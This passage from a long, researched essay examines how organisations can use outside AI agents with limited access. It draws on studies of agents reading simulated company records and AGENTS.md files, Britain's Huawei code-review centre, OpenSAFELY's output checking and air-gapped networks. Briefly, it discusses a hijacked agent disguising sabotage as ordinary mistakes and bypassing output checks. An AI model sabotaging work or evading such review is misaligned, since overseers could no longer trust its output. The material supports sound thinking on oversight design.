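If a brief leaves out what an agent needs, an obvious remedy is to let the agent read the company's records. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. The researchers used software to generate a fictional financial technology company with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets, 3,506 recorded calls and 2,367 documents. Agents read these records through simulated versions of common business programs, such as Salesforce for sales and Zendesk for customer support. Of the six rights that make up access, the agents had an employee's right to read private data but no right to change shared systems.

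Read access was enough when the question or a document contained every rule the answer depended on. One such question was what percentage of customers in each size class had an urgent support ticket still open. The four strongest of six models answered 22 to 25 of 27 such questions correctly when they could run code. Without code, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 24 to 8, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 22 to 1. Running code mattered far more here than it did for agents fixing small Python bugs, because a script can go through thousands of records that a model would otherwise have to read itself.

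Gruenbaum and colleagues then wrote eight questions. Each depended on a fact that no document stated, and the most obvious record gave the wrong answer. One asked what discount the company owed a customer for poor service. The customer's contract record showed zero. But at the end of one of the customer's 23 recorded calls, a salesperson had promised five percentage points for every month in which the customer opened an urgent ticket, up to fifteen. The support system showed urgent tickets in four months, so the company owed the maximum of 15%.

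An outside agent would do badly on this question if the person writing the brief relied on the same misleading record. An employee who did not know about the promise would probably attach the contract and leave out the calls, and the agent would answer zero. Even agents that could read everything answered correctly in only 10 of 36 runs.

Each of the six models ran in two agent programs, only one of which could run code. The resulting twelve agents each tried every question three times. The best was Fable 5.1 in the program that could not run code.

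| What the agent had to find | Questions | All agents, correct runs | Best agent, correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that someone stated on a call | 4 | 54 of 144 | 12 of 12 |
| The method behind an old report | 1 | 12 of 36 | 3 of 3 |
| Which of two conflicting systems counts, when a record names it | 1 | 7 of 36 | 3 of 3 |
| Which of several similar records counts, with only dates as evidence | 2 | 1 of 72 | 0 of 6 |

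In one of the two hardest questions, the agent had to identify which of several contract renewal offers, each with a different price increase, the customer Evidora Logistics had signed. No record marked the signed offer, but an agent could find it by comparing the signing date with the last day each offer's price was valid, since only one was still valid when Evidora signed. In the other question, the company had moved its engineering plans from one project in its tracking system to another, and the agent had to count tasks in the new one. The only clue to the move was that the old project had stopped changing.

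Across both questions, the twelve agents were right once in 72 runs. That answer came from GPT-5.6 Luna, which got nothing else right in its 48 runs across all eight questions, so luck may have played a part. The agents using the two best models made fewer requests for information on these questions than on any other, between 7 and 17 on average, and never declined to answer. They seem to have found a plausible record and stopped looking.

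Access to the records did not supply what an employee would know. Gruenbaum and colleagues describe the missing facts as the kind a new employee picks up in the first few weeks. But they did not test people, and a person with access only to these systems might fail too. The result also comes from just two questions about one invented company. Real companies' records might contain more or fewer clues, such as an email congratulating the sales team on a particular offer.

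Unlike employees, the agents also couldn't ask a colleague. A salesperson could probably have identified the signed offer in a minute. But an agent would have to recognise that it needed to ask, and these agents showed no sign of doubt on the hardest questions. For facts like these, one sentence from an insider in the brief could be more useful than access to the whole archive, and it would expose far less of the company's data.

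### Writing down what employees know

Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest giving agents a written collection of such facts, but have not yet tested one. Software projects already do something similar with AGENTS.md, a file for coding agents that usually describes how the code is organised, which commands build and test it, and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public projects have one.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, measured whether the files help. They gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent tried every task without a file, with the developers' file, and with an AI-generated one. The researchers ran tests to check whether the code worked.

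The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and the AI-generated files lowered it by 2%. Either change could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of file was statistically significant. Both kinds led agents to run more tests and read more of the code, which raised the computing cost by about a fifth on average, though by less for three of the four agents. Descriptions of how the code was organised did not help agents find the right files sooner.

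Agents followed the instructions developers wrote, so the small effect on success does not come from agents ignoring them. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used uv 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not mention it.

The experiment probably understates what written knowledge is worth to an outsider. Many of the original task descriptions were too vague to test, and some were empty, so Gloaguen and colleagues had an AI model rewrite each one with a precise specification and the expected behaviour. The model could see the developers' solution but was told not to reveal it. Even the agents without a file therefore started with a better brief than most employees would write. The experiment measured how much general notes about a project add to a good specification, which seems to be very little for small Python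 tasks.

This appears to conflict with the experience of Microsoft's .NET team, where Toub concluded that preparation, including written instructions, mattered more than the choice of model. The results may differ because .NET is harder to build, so giving an agent the right commands helps more. Gloaguen and colleagues also suspect that models have already learned the usual Python tools in training.

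The experiment and the .NET team also used different acceptance checks. Some of the .NET team's rules, such as not making private code accessible just to test it, rule out code that would pass its tests but that a maintainer would not want. An agent that follows such a rule may pass no more tests but still save a reviewer from writing a comment. METR found that maintainers would refuse many patches that pass the tests, so rules like these could help with many patches. Neither the experiment nor Toub's record measures this benefit directly.

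The extra computing is cheap in comparison. With the developers' files, Claude Code's average cost per task rose from $1.15 to $1.30. If an insider's hour costs $100, as in the earlier example, those 15 cents pay for about five seconds of a reviewer's time. The time developers spend writing the file and keeping it correct costs more. That effort seems worthwhile for short rules that an agent could not work out from the code, particularly when many tasks need them, but not for long descriptions of things the agent can find for itself.

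One short rule of this kind would be a note such as "the current engineering plan is in the new project". Agents usually follow written instructions, so the note might well have helped them answer one of the two questions they failed at the simulated company. But employees rarely think to write down what everyone around them already knows.

### How complete a brief should be

Builders and their clients have a similar problem. In *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (2001), Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis model construction contracts in which the client decides how much to spend on a detailed design before work begins. A more complete design makes later changes less likely, but it costs more to prepare, especially for a complex building.

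The client also chooses how to pay. Under a fixed-price contract, the builder keeps any savings, so it has a strong reason to hold costs down. But if the design needs to change, the two sides have to renegotiate, and the builder knows better than the client what the change will cost. The bargaining can waste time and money or prevent a worthwhile change. Under a cost-plus contract, the client pays whatever the work costs plus a fee, so the builder has little reason to economise, but changes are easy to agree. Bajari and Tadelis conclude that simple projects suit a detailed design and a fixed price, while complex projects suit a less complete design and a cost-plus contract.

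The Remote Labor Index resembles the fixed-price arrangement. The agent gets one complete brief, which nobody can change, and delivers once. This is reasonable for a logo but a poor way to buy work whose requirements become clear only after the client has seen a draft. Outsider access does not require this arrangement. An insider can send an agent a short brief, look at the result and ask for changes as often as necessary, without giving it access to internal systems.

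This flexible arrangement is more attractive with agents than with builders. Most AI companies charge for the tokens an agent uses whether or not the client accepts the result, so an agent is already closer to a cost-plus contractor. The client also doesn't have to negotiate changes, and another draft may cost only a few dollars. The main expense is the time an insider spends noticing what is wrong and explaining it.

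Suppose a thorough brief takes S hours to write and leads to an acceptable result after one review of r hours. A short brief takes s hours but needs n reviews. The short brief takes less insider time if:

(n − 1)·r < S − s

Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough brief takes four hours to write, a short one takes one hour, and each review takes 45 minutes. If the thorough brief needs one review, the short brief is quicker as long as it needs fewer than five. This calculation leaves out the delay between drafts and the interruption each review causes to someone's other work.

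It also assumes that the reviewer can recognise a mistake. This is realistic for a cartoon advertisement, where a client can see that the movement does not match the voice, but much less so for the question about Evidora's contract, where a wrong offer looks just like the right one. A reviewer who does not already know which offer the customer signed would probably accept the agent's answer. Further drafts would not help, and neither would a second AI agent that compared the answer with the brief, because the brief does not include that fact.

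An organisation can keep a brief short when mistakes are easy to spot and correct. It needs to include more when a mistake would look plausible, or when acting on one would do serious harm. Most of the effort of writing the brief should go into facts that neither the agent nor the reviewer could discover from the work itself, and the person writing it may not be the one who knows them.

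## Britain's centre for reviewing Huawei's code

A telephone company can't judge a mobile base station just by looking at it, because what the machine does with calls and data depends on software that the supplier wrote. Britain had this problem with Huawei, a Chinese company that became a prominent supplier there after winning work on BT's network upgrade in 2004. In 2010 the government and Huawei agreed to set up a centre to examine the company's products for risks to national security.

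The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. An Oversight Board reported on it to the government every year from 2015 to 2021. The Board's reports are probably the best public record of insiders trying to use a large supplier's software without trusting the supplier, though the centre did not review AI agents' work.

### Who ran the centre

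Huawei owned the centre and paid for all of it. However, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*, the centre's first obligation was to meet the requirements of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later took over the government's side of the arrangement. The centre's head in 2014 had spent 40 years at GCHQ. All staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and recruits worked under escort until they received it, typically for six months.

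The head of the NCSC chaired the Oversight Board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Government departments and telecoms operators also had seats. The accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year and repeatedly reported no major concerns.

Few people could do the work. According to the Board's *Annual Report 2016*, the centre received 359 job applications between April and December 2015 and made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, but one withdrew before starting. The centre had 30 staff at the time of that report, 38 at the end of 2018 and 39 at the end of both 2019 and 2020. Its budget was 60% higher in 2018 than in 2017, partly because it moved to a larger building. The Board did not give the amount in pounds.

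### How code came in and findings went out

The centre asked Huawei for the source code and the hardware it ran on. Huawei had 30 days to deliver code and 12 weeks to deliver hardware. In 2019 it was late with 3 of 27 software requests and 5 of 30 hardware requests, and one of the late software deliveries delayed a review.

Reviewers carried out two kinds of evaluation. In a product evaluation, they examined one product in isolation, mostly with automated tools that scanned the code or sent the product malformed data. In a solution evaluation, which took more work, they rebuilt part of an operator's network, using its real settings where possible, and attacked it as an adversary might. Huawei delivered a great deal of code that was not used in the finished product, so the centre also wrote tools to identify the code that was.

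The NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. The centre prioritised types of equipment by how widely operators used them, how sensitive their data was and how easily an attacker could reach them.

From 2012 the centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the details until British networks were protected. The Board's *Annual Report 2020* says this happened in 2019.

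None of these findings could stop an operator from installing a product. One operator installed a text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation, expecting to upgrade later to a version that the centre could evaluate. It had not upgraded when the Board published its *Annual Report 2018*. The centre could only advise operators, and insiders can likewise refuse an outside agent's work.

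### Matching the source code to the running program

Network equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. A supplier could show reviewers harmless source code and install a binary made from different code, or it could send them the wrong version by mistake. In either case, the review would prove nothing about the equipment in use.

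Reproducible builds are a way to check. The method works as follows:

1. The supplier hands over all the source code for one version of a product, together with the compiler, the other build tools and their exact versions and settings.
2. The reviewer installs these on a clean machine and compiles the code.
3. The reviewer separately obtains the binary that the supplier released, and confirms that it is the one running on the equipment.
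4. A program compares the two binaries bit by bit.
5. If they are identical, the reviewed source does produce the running program. If they differ, the reviewer has to explain every difference or treat the product as unverified.

Two binaries compiled from the same code can differ for harmless reasons. Many compilers, for example, write the date or the name of a folder into the binary. Developers can prevent this by setting the date and other such details to fixed values before compiling. The British centre accepted binaries that were equivalent but not identical, as long as it could explain the differences.

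Reproducible Builds (2019), an open-source project, promotes a method for agreeing on whether a build was compromised. Several people can compile the same code on separate machines, and if one gets a different result, they know to investigate.

A match still leaves two risks. If the supplier's compiler secretly inserts extra code, the reviewer's copy of that compiler will insert it too and the binaries will match, so the reviewer needs to get the compiler from someone else or have good reason to trust it. The reviewed source may also be full of flaws. The Board emphasised in its *Annual Report 2019* that linking source to binary gives no assurance that the product is secure or well made.

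The centre first tried to match source code to a Huawei product in 2011 but failed because Huawei's delivery team had sent only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and finished resending it by December 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so the centre had spent years reviewing incomplete copies.

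Having all the code was not enough, because Huawei could not reliably rebuild its own products. Reviewers found that its build machines still contained leftovers from earlier builds when they started new ones. Some compilers gave different results depending on the machine's settings, and components with the same version number contained different code. By mid-2018, after a lot of effort on both sides, one broadband product could be rebuilt consistently, but British operators could not install that version because their networks did not meet its requirements.

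The centre had matched eight product builds by the end of 2019. The NCSC still doubted that this would last, because Huawei had achieved it through a special project for Britain, not through its normal way of making software. The Board's *Annual Report 2021* says that Huawei met the standard for eight builds in 2020, and that it had promised to do so for all official releases of network products sold in Britain from that December.

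### Hundreds of flaws and hundreds of copies

| Year | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations completed | Board's overall conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | 4 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2015 | 10 | 4 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | 27 | 3 | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | 3 | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 42 | 4 | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24 | 5 | No overall improvement in quality |

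The drop in 2020 came mainly from Covid restrictions, since staff could do the most sensitive work only inside the secure building. In 2019, the busiest year, 39 people completed 46 evaluations, or little more than one each. Some of them were managers or built tools, and the centre also wrote other reports, so evaluations took only part of the staff's time. Even so, the time insiders need to review a piece of work (r in the cost formula) was probably hundreds of hours for a typical product.

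The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. Many were basic mistakes, such as unchanged default passwords or data written past the end of the memory set aside for it. The NCSC attributed the increase to better reviewing and a few very badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products had become worse. The count is a poor measure of safety because it rises when reviewers get better.

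A comparison of two versions of Huawei's 4G base station software shows why the reviews took so long. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, as well as 304 partial copies. If someone discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, engineers would have had to find and check every copy, while a product with a single copy would need only one repair. Huawei had cut the numbers to 6 full and 17 partial copies in the newer version, but it still seemed to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

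The reviewers also looked for functions that copy data without checking whether it fits in the space available. Huawei's own rules banned them. On one circuit board that handled data from untrusted sources, about 11% of the direct calls to one family of copying functions, and 22% of those to another, were to unsafe versions. Some of the source code gave an unsafe function the name of a safe one, so lines that used it appeared to follow the rules. The Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

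Huawei's fixes also needed review. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment for home and office connections, and British operators had to take extraordinary measures to protect their networks. Huawei fixed the flaws on time, but the fix added a command that switched off other protective checks.

### Why the Board became less confident

The Board's early reports and its *Annual Report 2017* concluded that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated. In July 2018 the Board offered only "limited assurance", for two main reasons. The centre could not show that the code it had reviewed was the code running in British networks. Many products also relied on another company's old operating system, and existing long-term support for that system would end in 2020, before Huawei planned to retire the products.

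The 2019 report was harsher. Huawei had made no material progress, and the NCSC rejected its plan for repairing the 4G base station. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving how it made software, but the Board wanted to see results in several versions of several products before it would raise its assessment. Confidence remained limited in 2020. In 2021 the Board praised Huawei for fixing specific problems, but saw no overall improvement in quality. It expected to give better assurance if Parliament passed a new telecoms security law.

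Part of this decline in confidence came from the reviewers learning more. The Board had been most reassuring in the years when the centre was working from incomplete source code. The Board was assessing whether the country could manage the risks in the long term, and it said that limited assurance did not mean British networks had become more vulnerable. Even that limited confidence depended on knowing the existing equipment's defects fairly well. The NCSC expected new products to be harder to manage, partly because Huawei's teams worked so differently that findings about one product might not apply to another.

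Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) claims that the company's products were more stable and reliable than the industry average, and calls for common security standards across the industry. The centre found that Huawei fell short of what the NCSC considered good practice, but it examined only Huawei's equipment, so its findings don't show whether rival suppliers did better.

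### The decision to remove Huawei from 5G

In July 2020 the government announced that Huawei would be removed from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The order of events suggests that this was not a result of the centre's findings. In January 2020, after two reports of limited assurance, the government still allowed operators to use high-risk suppliers under certain conditions. One condition for Huawei was that the centre's work would continue.

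The policy changed after the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei in May. The Board had no input into either decision. The NCSC was concerned that the new sanctions would prevent it and the centre from providing enough assurance about some products, and it advised operators to stop buying those products.

Earlier sanctions had led Huawei to replace American components with parts from elsewhere. The centre expected to need more hardware analysis to be as confident in the modified products as in the originals, and this extra work might limit how many products Britain could use. The limits of review therefore affected the policy, but the removal is weak evidence that reviewing a distrusted supplier's code cannot work.

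### What carries over to agents

An agent's code also takes longer to review when it is long or untidy. In 2019, Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of the same Huawei 5G base station, and the versions differed so much that the centre had to analyse each operator's code separately. A single supplier can overload reviewers with duplicated code as badly as strangers overload open-source maintainers with the number of their pull requests. An organisation that limits how many changes its agents submit should also limit how much code each change adds, including copies of outside libraries.

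Finding flaws in an agent's work does not show that the rest is safe. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects in Huawei's products. But code messy enough to hide hundreds of accidental flaws could also hide a deliberate one, and a hijacked agent could disguise sabotage as an ordinary mistake. An organisation could estimate how much its reviewers miss by planting known flaws in some submissions, although a skilled saboteur's flaws might be harder to spot. A machine-checked proof can replace some of the reviewers' reading for properties that someone can state precisely.

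Insiders also need to control the build, which is usually easy with agents. When an agent submits source code in a pull request, insiders can compile it on their own machines instead of running a binary the agent made. They face the same problem as the reviewers of Huawei's code when an agent delivers only a finished product, such as a compiled program or an image like GPT-5.5's misleading bathroom picture. They can then ask for the underlying files and produce the program or picture again themselves. Changes to compilers, build scripts and tests deserve especially careful review, because one bad line there can affect everything the organisation builds afterwards.

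### Changes that an agent can make again

Much of the centre's difficulty came from reviewing old, tangled products that Britain already depended on. In 2010 the British authorities first demanded that Huawei keep proper track of its code and build tools, and the centre was still finding serious failures in 2018. Replacing the old operating system meant updating or swapping circuit boards across the country. Huawei and the operators had dealt with 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019, and a quarter still needed work a year later.

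An organisation can reject an agent's change before anything depends on it. It can also tell the agent to keep each change small, limit it to a single purpose and add no new libraries. Automated checks can enforce some of these rules before a person reads any code. An agent that breaks them can start again with little effort, whereas the NCSC spent years asking Huawei to reorganise its work.

Huawei's faulty repair shows that the new version still needs a proper review. A rewrite therefore saves insiders time only if the tidier version is much quicker to check, or if the organisation can reject the first version without reading it closely.

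Small changes can also add up to a tangled product. At the rate Stripe merges its agents' work, duplicate code could build up even if every change looked reasonable by itself, so somebody has to review the whole codebase from time to time. Agents can then do much of the tidying, as the Copilot agent did in the .NET project.

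## Research on health records that the researcher never sees

Britain's Huawei centre inspected code from outside. An organisation that holds private data must also inspect anything it releases, because even a table of results can reveal something about a person in the data.

The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford built OpenSAFELY so that researchers could analyse patients' GP (family doctor) records in England without seeing them. They send code to run where the records are held and get back only summaries that trained people have checked. These human researchers have about as little access as an outside AI agent.

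Removing names from the records would not protect patients well enough. According to the platform's guide, *OpenSAFELY in detail*, someone could still find a celebrity's whole medical record by searching the data for facts that are already public. The British Medical Association, the Royal College of GPs and the privacy group medConfidential all objected to earlier plans for analysing GP records nationally, but supported OpenSAFELY. For many studies, the realistic alternative was therefore probably no access at all, and comparing OpenSAFELY with full access would overstate how much researchers lose through its restrictions.

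### From dummy data to a released table

*Clinical coding of long COVID in English primary care* used OpenSAFELY to measure how often GPs recorded long COVID among 58 million patients. A researcher repeating the study today would give up a right at every stage and get a substitute for it.

The researcher cannot read private data while writing her code. She uses public descriptions of the tables and dummy data, which are randomly generated records with the same structure as the real ones. In ehrQL, the platform's query language, she might ask for each patient's age, region and first long COVID code. She then writes the analysis in R, Python or Stata and tests it on the dummy data until it runs without errors.

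OpenSAFELY also requires the researcher to archive her code on GitHub, and it logs every run in public. She may keep the code private while she develops it, but the platform publishes it along with the results. Even if she abandons the project, the code becomes public within 12 months of running on real records. This scrutiny replaces some of the trust that an employer would place in an insider.

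The researcher also cannot log into the machines that hold the records. She uses a website to request a run of her code, and the platform packages the code with the software it needs and runs it in the data centre of the company that already stores the records.

When the run ends, the researcher still cannot open the extracted records. A viewer called Airlock shows her summary tables, graphs and error logs inside the secure environment, and blocks very large files and certain file types.

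The researcher also can't take her results away without approval. She first checks them for anything that might identify a patient and explains each file on a form. Two trained checkers, who can't see the patient records either, then mark each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. A file is released only if both approve it. If a table showed a single long COVID patient in a small town, for example, they might tell her to combine several towns and submit it again.

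New users have few colleagues who know the data, so OpenSAFELY pairs them with an experienced researcher, called a co-pilot, who helps them very intensively at first. An outside agent would need to get the same knowledge from a person or written instructions. In the cost formula, a co-pilot's hours would count toward h, the time insiders spend helping with the work.

None of this can start until NHS England, the public body responsible for the data, approves the project. NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform* invited applications for research beyond COVID-19 from 23 February to 30 April 2026 and promised decisions by 31 May, so someone who applied on the first day could have waited three months before running anything.

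### Ten minutes of checking and days of waiting

OpenSAFELY reports that by spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used its platform for over 200 projects and published over 100 outputs. By 12 June, it had numbered 26,291 requests to run code in its public log. A single request can contain many jobs, and one from September 2025 in the *Event log* had 896.

OpenSAFELY covers over 58 million patient records, according to Okafor (2025) in *Understanding ehrQL Feature Usage in OpenSAFELY for Health Research*. As of January 2026, however, researchers temporarily had no access to the records held by Optum, one of the two main suppliers, because Optum and NHS England had not yet agreed on funding.

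The best figures on output checking come from the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023), which covers 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022. Checkers answered 49% of them within two days and 91% within seven. They also timed their work on 75 requests, of which about 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% less than thirty. The institute gave similar times in *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025).

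Requests therefore spent most of the delay waiting for a checker. By late 2022, researchers were submitting more than 40 requests a month. If two checkers each spent 10 to 15 minutes on a request, 40 requests would take 13 to 20 hours of checkers' time. The work still needs qualified people, who have to take a course and pass an exam. *The OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (Bennett Institute, 2023) describes a core team of a dozen checkers, all of them researchers who also use the platform. An organisation could shorten the wait by keeping a checker on duty, but it would then pay for hours when no requests arrived.

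These times also run only until the checkers' first answer. A researcher who has to change a table joins the queue again.

OpenSAFELY is one of many trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where approved researchers analyse sensitive data. DARE UK, a programme that supports these environments, surveyed 63 British organisations and found that they support nearly 7,000 active projects a year. *SACRO*, a project to automate part of output checking, describes the manual checks as a major bottleneck. People now use its software, and DARE UK's *Testing SACRO in the wild* describes how their feedback is shaping it.

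### Exploratory work and odd records

OpenSAFELY suits researchers who know in advance which summary of each patient's record they need. Its query language produces one row per patient, as the Bennett Institute's *How (and why) we work with patient-level data in OpenSAFELY* (2026) explains. Someone studying a drug can extract each patient's first prescription, last prescription and the number in between, but not a list of them all. Researchers can reformulate many questions to fit this format.

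Exploratory work is harder. The Bennett Institute (2025) regards this partly as an advantage, because working with dummy data encourages researchers to start from a hypothesis and discourages them from changing the analysis midway. This discipline is useful for testing whether a vaccine works, but less helpful for browsing the records for a pattern that nobody has thought of.

Finding odd records is the task least suited to this setup. Random dummy data will not contain a medical practice that used the wrong code for two years, or a patient whose weight was entered in pounds instead of kilograms. Code can count implausible values in the real data, but the researcher can't open one of those records to find out what happened, and a table describing one strange patient would not pass the output check. The platform also leaves out free text, according to *Identifying Care Home Residents in Electronic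 Health Records*, so any explanation a doctor typed into the notes is unavailable too.

Researchers who want to train an AI model on patient records and use it elsewhere need a way to show that it is safe to release. The model may have memorised parts of people's records, and a checker can't read through a file of several gigabytes as they would a table of results. The privacy group medConfidential argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that researchers should test such models inside the secure environment and take out only what they learn. That would work for a finding about which patients benefit from a drug, but not for a model that hospitals want to run themselves.

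### What slow feedback costs an agent

Writing the analysis is the easy part of this work for agents. ScienceBlog describes a test in which AI-written code estimated the age of placentas, in weeks of pregnancy, from about 350,000 chemical markers on their DNA. Its average error was 1.12 weeks, compared with 1.24 for the best human team, which had spent months on its models and used clinical information the AI didn't have.

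Agents can also check OpenSAFELY's published code without access to patient data. Jamie Cummins, a visiting researcher, built a tool called CodeBot that looks for differences between the analysis a paper describes and the one its code performs. In an account published by the Bennett Institute (2026), he says the prototype performs well on OpenSAFELY's papers, but he gives no error rate.

The agent runs into difficulty when it needs to learn something from the real records. Coding agents fixed small Python bugs nearly as well without running tests, because most of what they needed was in the code. But an agent can't learn how thousands of GPs actually recorded long COVID by reading code.

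Human researchers can correct their code faster than an outside agent could, because they can look at unreleased results in Airlock and run the code again without waiting for a checker. On 12 June 2026, for example, a University of Manchester project started a run at 15:24 that failed and another at 17:49 that succeeded. An agent on an AI company's servers cannot see Airlock, and pasting an unreleased table into its chat would bypass the output check. The agent either has to wait for checkers to approve each result or needs a researcher to read the results and tell it what to change in the code.

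Researchers seem to depend heavily on these unreleased results. The public log has about 130 requests to run code per project, while the 2021–22 figures show about five requests to release results per project, or roughly 25 runs for each release request. This ratio is approximate because the log includes internal tests and the two counts cover different periods. But if an agent needed a check after each run, it could need many times more checks than a person doing the same study.

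The delay also affects an agent more than a person. Suppose a study takes ten rounds, and each round consists of some work on the code followed by a wait for results. With n rounds, a working time of a and a wait of d, the total is:

Time = n·(a + d)

An agent might work for five minutes per round, and a researcher for a day.

| | Results after one minute | Results after one day |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, five minutes' work per round | 1 hour | 10 days |
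| Researcher, one day's work per round | 10 days | 20 days |

Ten rounds involve ten minutes of waiting with the faster feedback and ten days with the slower. The slower feedback doubles the researcher's total time but multiplies the agent's by about 240, so the agent goes from being 240 times as fast as the researcher to only twice as fast. If each round also needed two checkers for ten minutes each, the study would take more than three hours of their combined time.

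An agent can recover some of this loss by working on many studies at once, writing code for one while it waits for results from another. Each study still takes ten days, but if there are enough checkers, the agent may finish almost as many per month.

It can also ask several questions in one run. This works well when the questions are independent, such as whether a result holds for men, women and each age group, but badly when each answer determines the next question. If every result could lead to either of two further analyses, covering all the possibilities would take 7 analyses for three rounds and 1,023 for ten.

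A better method for long chains is to put the decisions into the code. The agent can write a program that tries a detailed statistical model, switches to a simpler one if too few patients have the condition, and reports only the final result. The intermediate results never leave the secure environment, so nobody has to check them for release. An agent can write dozens of such rules in minutes, so this is more practical for agents than it was for people. The method only helps with problems that the agent can foresee.

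Submitting more tables may also make each one harder to check. One table might count 120 long COVID patients in a town, and another 119 who are under 90. Subtracting the counts reveals that exactly one patient is 90 or older, which neither table shows alone. OpenSAFELY's release form therefore asks researchers how their results relate to other tables. A checker who receives hundreds of tables from an agent has far more combinations to consider, so checking time could grow faster than the number of tables.

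### Moving the agent next to the data

Another solution is to run the AI model inside the secure environment. The organisation lets it read private data but still denies it network access, so it can see real results within seconds but has no way to send them out.

Some environments do not allow outside AI models. UK LLC, which gives researchers access to data from long-running British studies, bars anyone from bringing in a pre-trained model or taking any model out. The policy dates from May 2026, and UK LLC expects to broaden what it allows in.

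In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), Nixon, Wright and colleagues, one of whom works at UK LLC, tested how useful such an agent might be. They used models that anyone can download and run on a good home computer, and gave them 20 data-preparation tasks from Next Steps, a survey that has followed a group of people in England from age 14 to 32. In each task, an agent received the raw files, a description of the data and detailed instructions, then wrote R code, ran it and corrected its errors. The researchers compared the resulting 102 variables with those that experienced colleagues had produced.

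| Model | Variables produced correctly | Tasks completed in full |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.1% | 53.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.6% | 38.3% |

The smallest model, Gemma 4 E4B, completed nothing, because it could not reliably produce output in the format that the agent program required.

These results probably overstate how well the models would do in practice. The instructions spelled out the logic of the code, so a person had already done much of the thinking. A categorical variable counted as correct if 95% of its entries matched. The human researchers' code is public on GitHub and may have been in the models' training data.

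Many of the mistakes are hard to notice. In an article for DARE UK, the same researchers warn that smaller models were much more likely to write code that ran normally but gave wrong results. They still recommend that secure environments offer local models. A researcher who can see the data is well placed to catch such errors, but checking 102 variables may take much of the time the agent saved.

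An organisation therefore has to choose between a stronger model that waits days for feedback and a weaker one that gets it at once. The weaker model is probably the better choice for cleaning messy data, where most problems appear only when the code runs on real records. The stronger one may do better at designing a study or writing a complicated analysis of clean data. Nixon and colleagues also mention running a model in an approved secure cloud or on an institution's own servers. That could combine a strong model with quick feedback, but the organisation would have to trust whoever runs the servers with its data.

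### Getting files into an isolated network

Code enters OpenSAFELY and results leave it over a network, so it has no physical air gap. Software and human checkers control what passes. OpenSAFELY fits only the looser meaning of "air gap" in NIST's glossary, a place where someone with authority reviews what leaves.

Military and intelligence organisations also have physically isolated networks, which still need documents and software updates. Britain's NCSC uses the term "cross domain" for moving data between areas with different levels of trust. In *Cross domain approach and architecture* (NCSC, 2026), it advises organisations to examine the risks in each data flow and not to expect a single device between two networks to eliminate them.

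The simplest method is to inspect files and carry them across on a USB drive or disk. Scanning them for known malware is not enough because, as the security company Logiq warns, a file can also attack the program that opens it or contain small programs called macros.

Larger flows can go through a data diode, a device that physically limits data to one direction. In one common design, a fibre-optic cable has a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, with no way to send light back. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) lists diodes alongside content filters as common technologies for this work. Under the section on *Diodes* in New Zealand's government security manual (GCSB, 2025), networks with one-way gateways use diodes to protect the more highly classified side. A diode that points inward lets files enter while keeping secrets from leaving by the same route. However, the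 sender can't get confirmation through the diode that a file arrived intact.

Converting a file into a simpler format can remove dangers hidden inside it. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes a method from earlier NCSC guidance called "transform and verify". Software rewrites a complicated file in a simple format, and separate hardware checks the new version before letting it through. For example, converting a word-processor document to plain text would remove any macros.

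Software is much harder to import, because converting a program into something simpler would usually stop it from working. According to the security company OPSWAT, installers, disk images and similar packages are difficult or impossible to inspect with ordinary tools. Some organisations first open them in an isolated area, where a malicious package can do little harm.

An agent outside such a network should therefore submit plain source code and use only libraries that are already inside, because each new library would make an easy import difficult. OpenSAFELY avoids this problem by publishing packages with the same versions of R, Python and Stata that its secure environment uses, so code that works outside will usually run on the same software inside. Plain text can still contain malicious code, so someone has to review what the program does as well as its format.

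Feedback is even slower across an air gap. When the agent's code fails, someone inside has to read the error log, remove anything secret and take the log out, and the corrected code has to go through the import process again. If a task needs many rounds, it may be quicker to bring a local model in once and let it work inside. But the model is a file of many gigabytes that nobody can read. Inspectors can confirm that it matches the developer's published copy, but they can't predict how it will behave once it can read everything on the network.

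## Proofs and verified programs that a computer checks

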